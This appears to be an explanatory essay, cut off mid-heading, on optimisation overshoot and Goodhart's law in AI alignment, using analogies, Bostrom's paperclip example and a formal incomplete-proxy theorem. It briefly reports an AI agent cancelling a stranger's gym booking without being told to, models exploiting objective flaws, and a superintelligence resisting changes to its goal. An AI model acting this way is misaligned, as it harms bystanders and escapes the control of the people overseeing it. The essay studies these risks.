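# Optimisation overshoot: can an AI pursuing a good goal destroy what people value?

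## What does it mean to overshoot a good goal?

Optimisation overshoot means pursuing an objective so far that the results get worse even as the pursuer's own score improves. The idea has roots in economics and the study of automatic control. People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now worry that a well-meant goal can do good when a weak system pursues it, but great harm when a very capable system pursues it as far as it can. They disagree about how likely such harm is and how severe it would be.

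### A school and its exam results

The head of a school wants its pupils to be well educated. Nobody can measure that directly, so the head goes by the share of pupils who pass a state exam and looks for whatever raises it, such as better teaching, longer hours or practice papers. The head is acting as an *optimiser*, a system that searches among possible actions or outcomes for those that score highest on some *objective*. The *true utility* is how good the education is by the standard of the families the school serves. The *proxy* is the measure the optimiser actually pursues in place of true utility, which here is the pass rate. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard the optimiser searches. A head who tries two hundred timetables, and will lose the job if the results disappoint, applies much more of it than one who tries two. In an AI system, more training, trying more options or greater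 capability increases the pressure.

As a made-up example, suppose the head moves *h* hours a week from other lessons to exam practice, and each hour adds two points to the pass rate, which is the proxy. The first hours also improve the education, because pupils get better at fractions and at reading a question, but each further hour displaces something more valuable than the hour before did. Suppose the gain in true utility is 6*h* − *h*². It peaks at 9 after three hours, returns to zero at six, and falls to −16 at eight, when the pass rate is up by sixteen points.

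Overshoot starts at three hours, when true utility begins to fall. Between three and six hours, the pupils are still better off than they were at the start, but less so than they were at three hours. After six hours, they are worse off than if the head had left the timetable alone. An argument for catastrophe has to show that true utility falls very far below its starting level, not just that it begins to fall.

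An optimiser applying pressure λ picks an option *x*(λ), which has proxy score *P*(*x*(λ)) and true utility *U*(*x*(λ)). The optimiser overshoots beyond some level λ* if true utility rises up to λ* and falls after it, while the proxy score keeps rising. If true utility merely levels off, the extra effort is wasted, but the optimiser has not overshot.

Schools offer some evidence that pressure to meet a target can either help or harm pupils. *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (Deming, Cohodes and colleagues, 2016) studied Texas high schools in the 1990s, which the state rated by the share of tenth-graders who passed exit exams. The pass rate a school needed to escape the lowest rating rose from 25% in 1995 to 50% in 2000, and a school that fell short risked layoffs or closure. The researchers compared year groups within the same school that faced more or less of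 this pressure, and found effects on pupils who had already failed an eighth-grade exam. Where a school was trying to avoid the lowest rating, these pupils became 4.7 percentage points more likely to pass the maths exam and 1.3 points more likely to earn a bachelor's degree, and at 25 they earned about $298 a year more. Where a school was trying to earn a high rating, pupils with the same record earned $748 less.

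Schools near the upper threshold could cross it by changing the results of a handful of pupils, and pupils in special education did not count towards the rating. Some schools therefore seem to have moved their weakest pupils into special education, which probably explains the loss. The two earnings figures do not show a rise and then a fall at any single school. The two thresholds mostly concerned different schools (those at the upper one were smaller and less poor), and exam scores did not rise at the upper one.

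### Three ways of going too far

An optimiser can produce too much of the target itself. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum productivity. The bottles have no defects, but the factory makes so many that unsaleable stock bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Cars can similarly be too safe. Quanta Magazine (2020) reported that extremely cautious self-driving cars go so slowly and brake so often that they make their passengers sick.

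A different failure occurs when an optimiser pursues a measure beyond the range where it tracks value. An example on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI alignment, is a Soviet story about a factory that officials graded on the number of shoes it made. The factory began making huge numbers of tiny shoes. The count had been a fair guide to the factory's usefulness while its managers were making shoes people could wear. The distinction between this case and the bottle factory is not perfectly sharp, because anyone can redescribe a bottle count as a failed measure of profit. The cases still differ because a customer would happily take any one bottle from the heap, while hardly anybody wants even one of the tiny shoes.

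An AI can also use extreme means to reach a modest end. Liming Zhu (2026) of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, described a user who gave a personal AI agent the job of booking gym classes. When the user asked it to move them up a waitlist, the agent cancelled somebody else's reservation without being told to. A rule about when to stop would have saved the bottle factory, and a better measure would have saved the shoe factory, but neither would have helped here. The user wanted only one place in one class, and the agent was right about what would count as getting it, so the harm came entirely from how the agent pursued it.

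### How good was the goal?

People call a goal "good" in several senses, and an argument that works for one sense can fail completely for another.

Some goals, such as "make people smile", are good only in ordinary conditions. The ordinary things people do that make others smile are mostly kind, so anyone who pursues the goal by choosing among them will usually act well. A strong optimiser also searches beyond these familiar actions, where nothing guarantees that making people smile is kind. Most of the famous thought experiments concern goals like this.

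Other goals are right on average but noisy. For example, an examiner's marks might equal each essay's merit plus an error that averages zero. The mark for an essay drawn at random is then correct on average, but the top mark out of a thousand is probably too high, because the essay that earned it was probably lucky as well as good. Depending on how the errors are distributed, selecting the highest score may only produce a result worse than its score suggests, or it may reduce true utility. This matters for reward models, the learned programs that predict human approval and supply the score for training many AI systems.

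Finally, a goal may be exactly right, meaning that *P*(*x*) equals *U*(*x*) for every option *x*, including options nobody has thought of. Overshoot is then impossible by definition, because whatever raises the score raises true utility equally. A system with such a goal could still do damage if it had false beliefs about the effects of its actions, but that is a separate problem and needs a different remedy. The claim that even a perfect goal would be ruinous if maximised is therefore either false or about a goal that isn't perfect.

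An objective is harder to get exactly right than it looks, because people often care how an outcome came about. The person who lost the gym reservation presumably did. When people do care about this, an objective that scores only outcomes is not exactly right, however well it ranks them.

### Neither malice nor incompetence

An optimiser can overshoot without wishing anybody ill. This is easy to miss in folklore, because so many of its genies cheat on purpose. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* (2014), the researcher Katja Grace's notes for one week of her online reading group on AI risk, distinguished two kinds of agent. The first is a genie that looks for ways to trick the person making the wish. The second does exactly what achieves the goal and nothing more, and violates the unspoken part of the wish as a side effect. Overshoot concerns the second kind.

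Overshoot also differs from ordinary malfunction. Grace gives the example of a satellite navigation device. If the driver types in the wrong address, the device guides the car fairly well to the wrong place. If somebody wires the device wrongly, it will most likely not work at all. Overshoot is like the wrong address because it requires a system that works. Grace points out that the worst failures of this type can happen only after people have succeeded in building an agent of unprecedented competence.

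A rough test, then, is whether the harm would shrink or grow if the system were more skilled. More skill reduces harm from incompetence but worsens harm from overshoot. The test helps with mixed cases, such as another one from Quanta Magazine, in which a self-driving car stalls in a San Francisco street because a plastic bag is blowing in front of it. The car is in a sense too cautious, but it would drive on if it could recognise plastic bags. By contrast, a car whose only objective was to avoid collisions would have a reason to crawl however good its cameras were.

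### Where the idea came from

Wiener first gave his warning in a lecture in Chicago in December 1959. Programs that played checkers (draughts) could already learn from past games and beat their programmers after ten to twenty hours of play. He concluded that machines could exceed their makers' understanding, and their speed troubled him most. An operator who cannot follow what a machine is doing may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. If people use a machine they cannot efficiently interfere with once it has started, he wrote, they need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want and not a mere imitation of it.

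His most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a push-button war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. In his warning, the harm depends on both a wrong purpose and the lack of any chance to step in. The owner of the bottle factory would have lost very little if he had looked in the warehouse in the first month.

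In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country chose the measure of money that had shown the steadiest relationship with incomes, but by 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart, later a chief adviser to the Bank of England, noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had picked as targets, by his own account in *Goodhart's law* (2018), which a central-banking blog reposted. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control things. He intended this as a throwaway joke, based on only limited observation. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers in 1976, traces the first reference to Goodhart's law to his paper on British monetary management.

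Two decades later, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known wording while writing about the audit of British universities: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following an earlier discussion by Keith Hoskin. Writers on AI alignment have since restated the law as the claim that a proxy for some value stops being a good proxy once it comes under optimisation pressure.

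Goodhart's law is a weaker claim than overshoot, because a measure can become uninformative while the thing it measured stays the same. Goodhart's explanation also depends on human reactions. People under control change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities may ignore this so that they can claim success. An AI system that searches through a very large number of options can find ones where the measure and the value differ without any of these reactions.

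The example most people now associate with the subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper describes a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose top goal is to make paperclips. The superintelligence turns first the whole earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories, and it resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom attributed this outcome to well-meaning programmers who make a big mistake in designing the goal system.

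The paperclip maker is a rather poor example of a good goal gone wrong, since paperclips were never worth much. A less famous possibility from the same passage fits better. It is a "false utopia" that people today might judge desirable, but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost. Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence with a friendly top goal would have every reason to keep it, and he favoured building one, with great care, as soon as possible. He did not conclude that strong optimisation is dangerous whatever the goal.

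Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls the general problem *perverse instantiation*, where a system fulfils its goal in a way that the people who set it would reject. John Danaher describes the main example in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers give a machine the goal of making people smile, with jokes in mind, and it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. When they forbid it to interfere directly with those muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When they change the goal to "make us happy", it puts electrodes into the brain's pleasure centres. On this account, human programmers don't foresee such options because habit and shared assumptions filter them out, and the machine may have no such filter.

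The smiling case also differs from the gentle curve of the school timetable. A weak system with this goal can do little better than tell jokes, and more optimisation pressure at first just produces better jokes. Once the system becomes capable of surgery, the highest-scoring option suddenly changes and true utility drops sharply. This may happen at a level of capability that nobody identified in advance.

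## What do the egg and other analogies show, and where do they mislead?

A cook who taps an egg too gently leaves the shell whole. A firmer tap opens it, and the contents fall into the bowl. A much harder blow bursts the yolk and mixes it with bits of shell. If the only test of success is whether the shell is broken, the egg is more likely to pass the harder the cook hits it.

In this analogy, the force of the blow stands for the optimisation pressure that an AI system's capability allows. "Break the shell" is the proxy, and the usable egg stands for what people value. The goal is good only in ordinary conditions. When a cook taps an egg with normal force, breaking the shell nearly always leaves the egg usable, so nobody thinks to mention the contents.

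To illustrate the curve with made-up numbers, suppose each unit of force halves the chance that the shell holds, and every four units halve the chance that the yolk stays whole. At force *F*, the shell breaks with probability 1 − 2^(−*F*). If the shell and yolk break independently, the cook gets a usable egg with probability (1 − 2^(−*F*)) × 2^(−*F*/4).

| Force | Shell breaks | Usable egg |
|---|---|---|
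| 1 | 50% | 42% |
| 2 | 75% | 53% |
| 4 | 94% | 47% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 25% |
| 16 | 99.998% | 6% |

The best force is about 2.3, which breaks the shell four times in five. Beyond that the cook overshoots, because the shell breaks more often but fewer eggs are usable. Someone who saw only the middle column would think that hitting harder always gave better results.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the same curve without the egg and compares it to overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training examples but does worse in new situations.

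The proverb that you can't make an omelette without breaking eggs describes a loss that someone knowingly accepts for the sake of a goal. Somebody might use it to argue that AI's medical benefits are worth some lost jobs, and an opponent would reply that the loss is too great. In the overshoot version, the cook gets no omelette, and nobody chose to lose it. An AI with an exactly right goal would not overshoot, but it might still break eggs in the proverb's sense, since it would accept any loss that was worthwhile by the standard of the people it served.

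Nobody appears to have published the egg as an analogy for overshoot, so it is best treated as a teaching example without an author. AI researchers have instead used egg-cracking as a challenge in expressing everyday knowledge in formal terms. In September 1997, Ernest Davis of New York University contributed "Cracking an Egg" to Commonsense Reasoning's *Problem Page*, a collection of such challenges. He described a cook opening a raw egg on the edge of a glass bowl, and asked what would happen if the egg hit the bowl very quickly, or if the cook tried the same thing with a coconut. Murray Shanahan wrote out the physics of the problem, using a logic for reasoning about actions, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*.

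This work was about predicting the mess, not about values. Still, Davis defined success much more fully than "the shell is broken". He wanted the entire contents in the bowl, the yolk unbroken and the two halves of the shell in the cook's fingers. Even that definition doesn't require the bowl to stay intact, and a hard enough blow would break it.

The published analogy most like the egg is probably a story in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI could cause human extinction. A man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he has a device that keeps resetting time until it gets a result that scores well. The device does not accept instructions in English, so he sets the score as her distance from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Moving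 her a short distance would have rescued her, but the score keeps rising with distance, so a nuclear explosion would score even higher than the gas explosion.

As with the egg, the amount of pressure matters. Firefighters rescue people more often than explosions throw them clear, so a device that only slightly favoured distance would more likely have led to a rescue than an explosion. Yudkowsky added a note in 2024 saying that the story is about how complex human values are, and that he did not mean it to show that an AI could not understand them.

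### King Midas, a death ray and hens

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then could not eat. The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the myth to explain what is wrong with giving a machine a fixed objective. He told Ariel Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, that a robot given the wrong objective pursues it "brilliantly to the destruction of mankind". A better robot would have asked Midas whether he was sure, and suggested pointing at the few things he wanted turned to gold.

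The Midas myth illustrates a wrong goal better than a goal pursued too far. Midas fails in the same way as the factory that made tiny shoes. His wish worked for the objects he had in mind but ruined his bread. Nothing in the story corresponds to hitting the egg harder, because the magic works at full strength from the start and stronger magic would not have made things worse. The nearest thing to optimisation pressure is the number of objects he touches.

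In *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays*, a post on LessWrong, engineers have to blow up Jupiter from a cavern under a volcano. They use crystals that emit a beam when struck. A harder strike makes the beam vastly more powerful and changes its direction in ways they can't fully predict. They practise at low power until they can predict the direction at the next setting with 97% confidence. At full power, the beam grazes the wall of the tunnel and destroys the Earth. Shielding does not help. An off switch does not help either, because the ray kills the operator before he can notice the misfire. The engineers also try an exorcism, which fails because the danger does not come from a will inside the crystal.

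The engineers' predictions fail outside the range where they tested them, which again resembles the shoe factory. But the story mostly shows how greater power makes an error more harmful. Better aim would completely solve the engineers' problem but wouldn't help the cook, because she already hits the egg exactly where she means to.

According to the post, the beam will kill everyone unless the aim is exact. A short proof in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that this conclusion needs a further assumption. Suppose a system and the people it serves score every available plan on the same scale, and their scores for any plan differ by at most ε. The system picks the plan it scores highest.

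- People score the chosen plan at most ε lower than the system does.
- The system scores the chosen plan at least as high as the plan people like best.
- The system scores the plan people like best at most ε lower than people do.

People therefore lose at most 2ε, however hard the system searches. If the scores run from 0 to 100 and never differ by more than one point, people lose at most two points.

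A beam one degree off target has a small error in angle but an enormous error in value, so it does not meet the proof's condition. The proof also does not show that AI systems meet this condition. As the paper points out, an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the plans that optimisation finds. In that case, the danger depends on where the large errors are and whether the system will find them, and the death ray analogy shows neither.

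The hens come from *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares use symmetry, a more neutral value, to test some people's hope that an AI that valued truth or beauty would look after humans because humans produce both. An AI that wanted symmetrical things could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical. If it did need humans, it would do better to clone or breed the most symmetrical ones and keep them with as few resources as possible.

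People already keep hens for their eggs because they have no more efficient way to make them. Factory-farm executives who mainly cared about the number of eggs kept the birds in very unpleasant conditions because that was cheapest, and farmers bred hens that laid faster. So keeping something for one product does not mean keeping it well. Some people do press farms to treat hens better, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they do so because they care about the hens themselves.

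In the egg analogy, the harm comes from the means, as it did when the AI agent cancelled a stranger's gym reservation. The customers get the eggs they wanted. A farmer under little pressure to cut costs can let the hens roam a yard, but one under heavy pressure may have to cage them.

Whether this counts as overshoot depends on whose standard defines true utility. An egg farm is meant to serve its customers, not its hens, and the customers get their cheap eggs. AI developers are at least trying to build systems that serve people, so humans would be in the hens' position only if that attempt had failed. The argument supports the conditional claim that if an AI values only something that people produce, people cannot count on it to treat them well. The hens are good evidence for that claim because they are a real case, unlike Midas and the death ray.

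### Cooks, spare eggs and vinegar

A cook cracking an egg adjusts her force as she goes and stops when she feels the shell give way. She can do this because she wants the egg and notices more than the state of the shell. An optimiser that is told only whether the shell is broken gets no such warning, but the people running it can look in the bowl. The analogy is therefore weaker for a system that people watch and can stop than for one they leave to finish alone.

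Eggs are also cheap and much alike. A cook who ruins one can hit the next more gently, and after centuries of practice the right force is common knowledge. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab in Paris, argues that nobody has this knowledge about general-purpose AI. According to the paper, there will always be gaps between what developers intend and what a trained system does, and without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can distinguish them from gaps that become harmful under strong optimisation. It concludes that there should be a limit on how far developers optimise such systems.

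That answers only part of the objection. The first person to crack an egg could not have calculated the right force either, but could have found it by starting gently. If developers cannot predict the breaking point, they have good reason to increase optimisation pressure in small steps and check the results. This approach fails if the damage appears too late or is too large to undo.

Perhaps the biggest weakness of the egg analogy is that it compares intelligence to force. A harder blow is only more of the same action, while a more capable system can choose from a wider range of actions, some of them gentler. Someone who had to remove an eggshell without fail could use a hammer, or they could leave the egg in vinegar for a day or two, which dissolves the shell and leaves the contents whole. The goal of removing the shell gives no reason to prefer either method. To predict which one a capable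 system would choose, we need to know what else it cares about and how much time and effort each method takes.

A system that understands more may still not choose the vinegar. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models with a good deal of human common sense still exploit flaws in their objectives, though that does not settle whether a much more capable AI would know when to stop. The egg analogy also does not explain why a machine would keep hitting a shell that was already broken. The same puzzle arises in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water after there is enough.

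### Learning from the first mistake

People who defend these analogies reply that feedback helps only if it arrives while there is still something to save. Wiener made this point about machines too fast for their operators to follow. In a passage Conn quotes, Russell and a co-author wrote that the risk comes from the "unpredictability and potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Midas's mistake, by contrast, is reversible in Ovid's version of the myth, where he washes the golden touch off in a river.

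Experts can also misjudge how much force is right. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes would be inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The scientists could correct their calculations for later tests, but nobody could do that after a mistake that killed everyone.

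*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* offers another analogy for this worry. An inventor can learn from earlier steam pumps, but has never heard of brakes and will die if there is any mistake in the engine. The post openly stipulates that a mistake is fatal, without giving a reason. A real steam engine would at worst kill its driver, but the post argues that a mistake like forgetting the brakes would kill everyone if made with a superintelligence. The story shows that a fairly ordinary engineering problem becomes very hard when there is only one attempt, but it provides no evidence that AI developers will have only one.

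Yudkowsky also treats the shortage of attempts as the main difficulty. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he says that a safe superintelligence is possible in principle, and that people could probably build one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work in practice. With such a textbook, the cook would know how hard to hit the egg. He is pessimistic because he believes that people, unlike a cook with spare eggs, can't learn from failed attempts.

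The disagreement is therefore largely about whether smaller failures will come first, and whether people will learn the right lessons from them. One commenter on *Poorly-Aimed Death Rays* argued that if an AI had no will of its own, people could run it slowly, with breakpoints, and model its outputs in advance. Another replied that any system which follows a command is already optimising something that affects the world. A third pointed out that nobody willed at least 97% of deaths worldwide. These replies show that a machine can do harm without a will, but not that running it slowly would fail.

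### How much can an analogy prove?

In an argument by analogy, we infer that because two things are alike in some known ways, a further feature of one also belongs to the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found an acceptable general rule for when such inferences are valid. Counting similarities does not work, because many of them are irrelevant. For example, "has the same colour as" relates swans in the same formal way that "is congruent with" relates line segments. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but this is no reason to expect congruent line segments to do the same.

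Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in 2008. As MinibearRex (2012) summarises it in *Seq Rerun Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, studying one thing usually does not help people understand another unless the two are alike at a deep level. The egg does have one deep similarity to an AI with a bad proxy, because in both cases the test covers only part of what matters and the pressure continues after the rest has begun to suffer. The similarity between a hard blow and a clever plan is much more superficial.

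The usual guidelines for judging an analogy can also conflict. An argument is more plausible if its conclusion is modest, but weaker if people know little about the things compared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on an axis. The philosopher Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive, since Reid concluded so little from it. John Stuart Mill appears to have rejected it, because people were ignorant of so much else about the planets that might matter. Both reactions would be reasonable responses to the egg, because "plausible" can mean either that a conclusion deserves investigation or that it has a particular probability. The egg gives people a reason to investigate whether a strong optimiser would ruin what they value, but they know too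 little about future AI systems to get a probability from it.

Writers can also choose an analogy to suit their purpose, comparing humanity's future to that of a caged hen to alarm readers, or to that of a well-loved dog to reassure them. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* argues that such choices matter because metaphors can influence how governments respond to AI.

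Real examples are less likely to mislead than invented ones, but they have limits too. In *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety*, Patrick McDonald recommends the example of six rooks at the Puy du Fou theme park in France. Staff trained them to put litter in a box that released a treat each time, and the birds sometimes dropped in pieces of wood instead. McDonald likes the example because nobody would think the birds had turned evil, as people may think of the paperclip maker. But to get from the rooks to a catastrophe, he has to assume that intelligence and moral sense are unrelated, and the rooks' behaviour is no evidence for that.

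An analogy can still prove that something is possible. The egg is a counterexample to the belief that if a little pursuit of a goal does good, more pursuit must do more good, and one counterexample is enough to refute that belief.

A cook could replace the made-up figures in the egg table with real ones by breaking a few hundred eggs, but those figures would not help anyone estimate the risk of catastrophe from an AI system. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) defines the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if a system pursued it to the extreme. It distinguishes this from a prediction that extinction will happen, and from an estimate of how much optimisation would cause it. Even if the hypothesis is true, developers might never build a system that goes to such extremes, or people might stop it first.

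## Why do the things a goal leaves out get sacrificed?

A cook whose only test is whether the shell broke can ruin the yolk, because the test leaves it out. Stuart Russell (2014) made a more general claim in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge.org. If a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable.

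An optimiser tends to sacrifice things its goal leaves out when they use resources that could raise its score. Cutting them doesn't raise the score by itself, but it frees those resources. For example, if a school timetable is optimised for the pass rate, and maths counts towards that rate but music doesn't, the timetable with the highest pass rate probably has no music in it, because each hour of music could go to maths. A choir that volunteers ran on Saturdays would be safe, because closing it would free no lesson time.

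### A world with limited resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this reasoning into a mathematical model. A list of numbers represents the state of the world, with one number for each feature people care about, such as health or beauty. True utility rises with every feature. The model has three other parts:

- **A resource limit.** Every state has a cost, which goes up whenever any feature goes up. The optimiser can reach only states whose cost is within a fixed limit.
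- **Lower bounds.** Each feature has a minimum below which it cannot fall.
- **An incomplete proxy.** The proxy depends on some of the features but not all of them, and it rises with each feature it includes.

The optimiser moves between states that the limit allows, by a route the model does not specify, until the proxy is as high as it can be. The proxy is good only in ordinary conditions, because more of the features it includes is better as long as nothing else has to be given up for them.

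Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of these four quantities. Their squares cannot add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to increase only revenue and engagement quality. True utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting level. The same thing happens whichever two features the designers choose.

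The best achievable state has 5 of each feature, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero and the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, the system ends with about 7.1 of each of those and none of the other two, for a total of about 14.1.

### The proof

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. To see why, suppose the proxy includes only happiness, and the optimiser has settled on the state with the highest score its resources allow, while some beauty above the minimum remains. Reducing that beauty would free resources to increase happiness, so the score could not have been the highest possible.

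1. Reduce beauty by a small amount. The proxy score stays the same, because beauty is not part of it.
2. The cost of the state falls, because every feature costs something.
3. Spend the saving on happiness. Costs change smoothly, so some increase is always small enough to afford.
4. The proxy score is now higher than before, so the original state did not have the highest score after all.

The same argument applies to every omitted feature that is still above its minimum. It holds however small the gain is, so an optimiser would give up all the remaining beauty for a trivial amount of extra happiness. This is why the features end at their minimum rather than just a bit lower than people would like. The argument would fail if beauty used nothing that happiness needed, or if the proxy stopped rising once there was enough happiness.

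The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof also covers proxies that people choose because they correlate with what people value. Suppose people care only about one feature but measure another because the two have gone together in the past. If the two compete for resources, maximising the measured feature pushes the valued one to its minimum.

However, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that pushing a feature to its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose two features take the same resources per unit, but a unit of one is always worth twice as much as a unit of the other. The best plan is then to put all the resources into the more valuable feature, and a proxy that leaves out the other does no harm. Showing that an incomplete proxy is harmful therefore requires a further assumption about what people value.

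### Happiness without beauty

Neth gives a small example with two features, happiness (*x*) and beauty (*y*). True utility is *x* + *y*, but the proxy is *x* alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and the resource limit is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses twice as much of the resource as the one before.

Suppose the world starts with 3 units of each. This uses 8 + 8 = 16 units of resources and leaves 4 unused. The table shows an optimiser that first puts those 4 units into happiness and then starts to trade beauty away.

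| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No unused resources left | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| One unit of beauty gone | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two units gone | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| End | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The best state the resources allow has about 3.32 of each feature and a total value of 6.64, so the optimiser comes close to it on the way. Overshoot begins once the unused resources run out. Each trade of beauty for happiness then yields less than the one before, and giving up the last unit of beauty adds only 0.08 units of happiness. An optimiser could take a different route, for example by giving up beauty before it had used up the spare resources, but it would end in the same state.

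The outcome is different if the world starts with 2 units of each feature, which gives a true utility of 4 and uses only 8 of the 20 units of resources. The optimiser first raises happiness to 4, leaving beauty unchanged, and true utility rises to 6. It then trades beauty away as before, and true utility falls to 4.25. It has overshot, but people are still slightly better off than at the start.

Neth distinguishes two ways to measure the loss. Compared with the best achievable state, the proxy loses about 2.4 from either start. This is the figure to use when deciding whether to switch to a better objective. Working out what people really value and pursuing it would be worthwhile if the effort reduced true utility by 1 unit, but not if it reduced it by 3. Compared with doing nothing, the proxy loses 1.75 from the better start and gains 0.25 from the worse one.

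### How bad can it get?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell looked for a condition that would guarantee harm from any incomplete proxy, and settled on one called compactness. It requires that, for any level of true utility, however low, the states that are within the resource limit and at least that good form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the lower bounds. This means that the set includes its own edges and does not go on forever in any direction. Roughly speaking, any big enough change to the world must either exceed the resource limit or be bad.

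The example of happiness and beauty meets this condition. Happiness cannot go above about 4.32, because it would need more than 20 units of resources on its own. If beauty could keep falling without limit, happiness could not make up for it, and true utility would also fall without limit. The condition is not met when one feature is always worth twice as much as the other, because giving up some of the less valuable feature always allows a gain worth more than the loss.

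According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is dangerous. A proxy is dangerous if, for any level of true utility, however low, the optimiser will eventually push the world below it, provided that an unmentioned feature can fall far enough. In the example, where beauty cannot go below zero, true utility ends at 4.25. If the minimum were −1, it would end at about 3.29, and even the world that started at 4 would be worse off. If the minimum were −10, it would end at about −5.7.

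Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that, with some technical assumptions, compactness holds whenever each extra unit of a feature adds less and less true utility relative to its cost, until the gain is close to nothing. Diminishing returns and rising costs both have this effect, and both are common.

Neth objects that compactness is in one way too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. The world that starts with 2 units of each feature meets the condition, yet the optimiser improves it, which Neth attributes to the lower bound on how far a feature can fall.

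Neth also objects that compactness is too strong, because it cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get. Suppose true utility can never fall below zero. Every feasible state is then at least that good, and because the condition ignores the lower bounds, the feasible states go on forever as features fall, so compactness fails. But an optimiser can still sacrifice what the proxy leaves out. Neth shows this by converting *x* + *y* to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*x* + *y*))). The ranking of states doesn't change, so the best state is the same and the proxy still leads to a world without beauty, but compactness no longer holds.

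### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Both concern whether a good world needs some of what the proxy leaves out.

*Minimal Balance* requires that whenever true utility is at its maximum, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. An optimiser that settles on a final state leaves all the unmentioned features at their minimum, so it cannot end in the best state. This argument proves only that people could have done better. It requires very little agreement about values, since people need to agree only on which state is best.

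*Actual Balance* requires that some feature the goal leaves out is above its minimum now, and that every state that available resources allow with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both hold, the optimiser eventually leaves people worse off than when it started. People need to be able to rank the relevant states as better or worse, but not to say by how much.

In the example, a world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for the world that starts at 6 but not for the one that starts at 4. Minimal Balance holds for both because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty.

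Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining the features as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. A proxy represents only some of them, and a good settlement would be unlikely to leave all the others with nothing. For Actual Balance, he gives the example of a university department that counts its publications. The department might do better by publishing many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for their having no significance at all.

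Actual Balance comes close to assuming the theorem's conclusion. Anyone who agrees that the world would be worse than it is now without some feature has already accepted most of the argument, and the theorem adds only that an optimiser would eventually remove that feature. Still, the condition shows what people would have to disagree about in a particular case. Few would deny that it holds for a proxy that leaves out personal freedom. It is more doubtful when doctors pursue survival and ignore comfort for a patient close to death, because the patient's present state is so bad.

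The two conditions also don't show how large the loss would be, because they depend only on the order of the states. On Neth's scale from 0 to 1, the fall in true utility from 6 to 4.25 becomes a fall from 0.998 to 0.986. The order of the states is the same, but a loss of 29% has become a loss of about 1%.

### What if the goal mentions everything?

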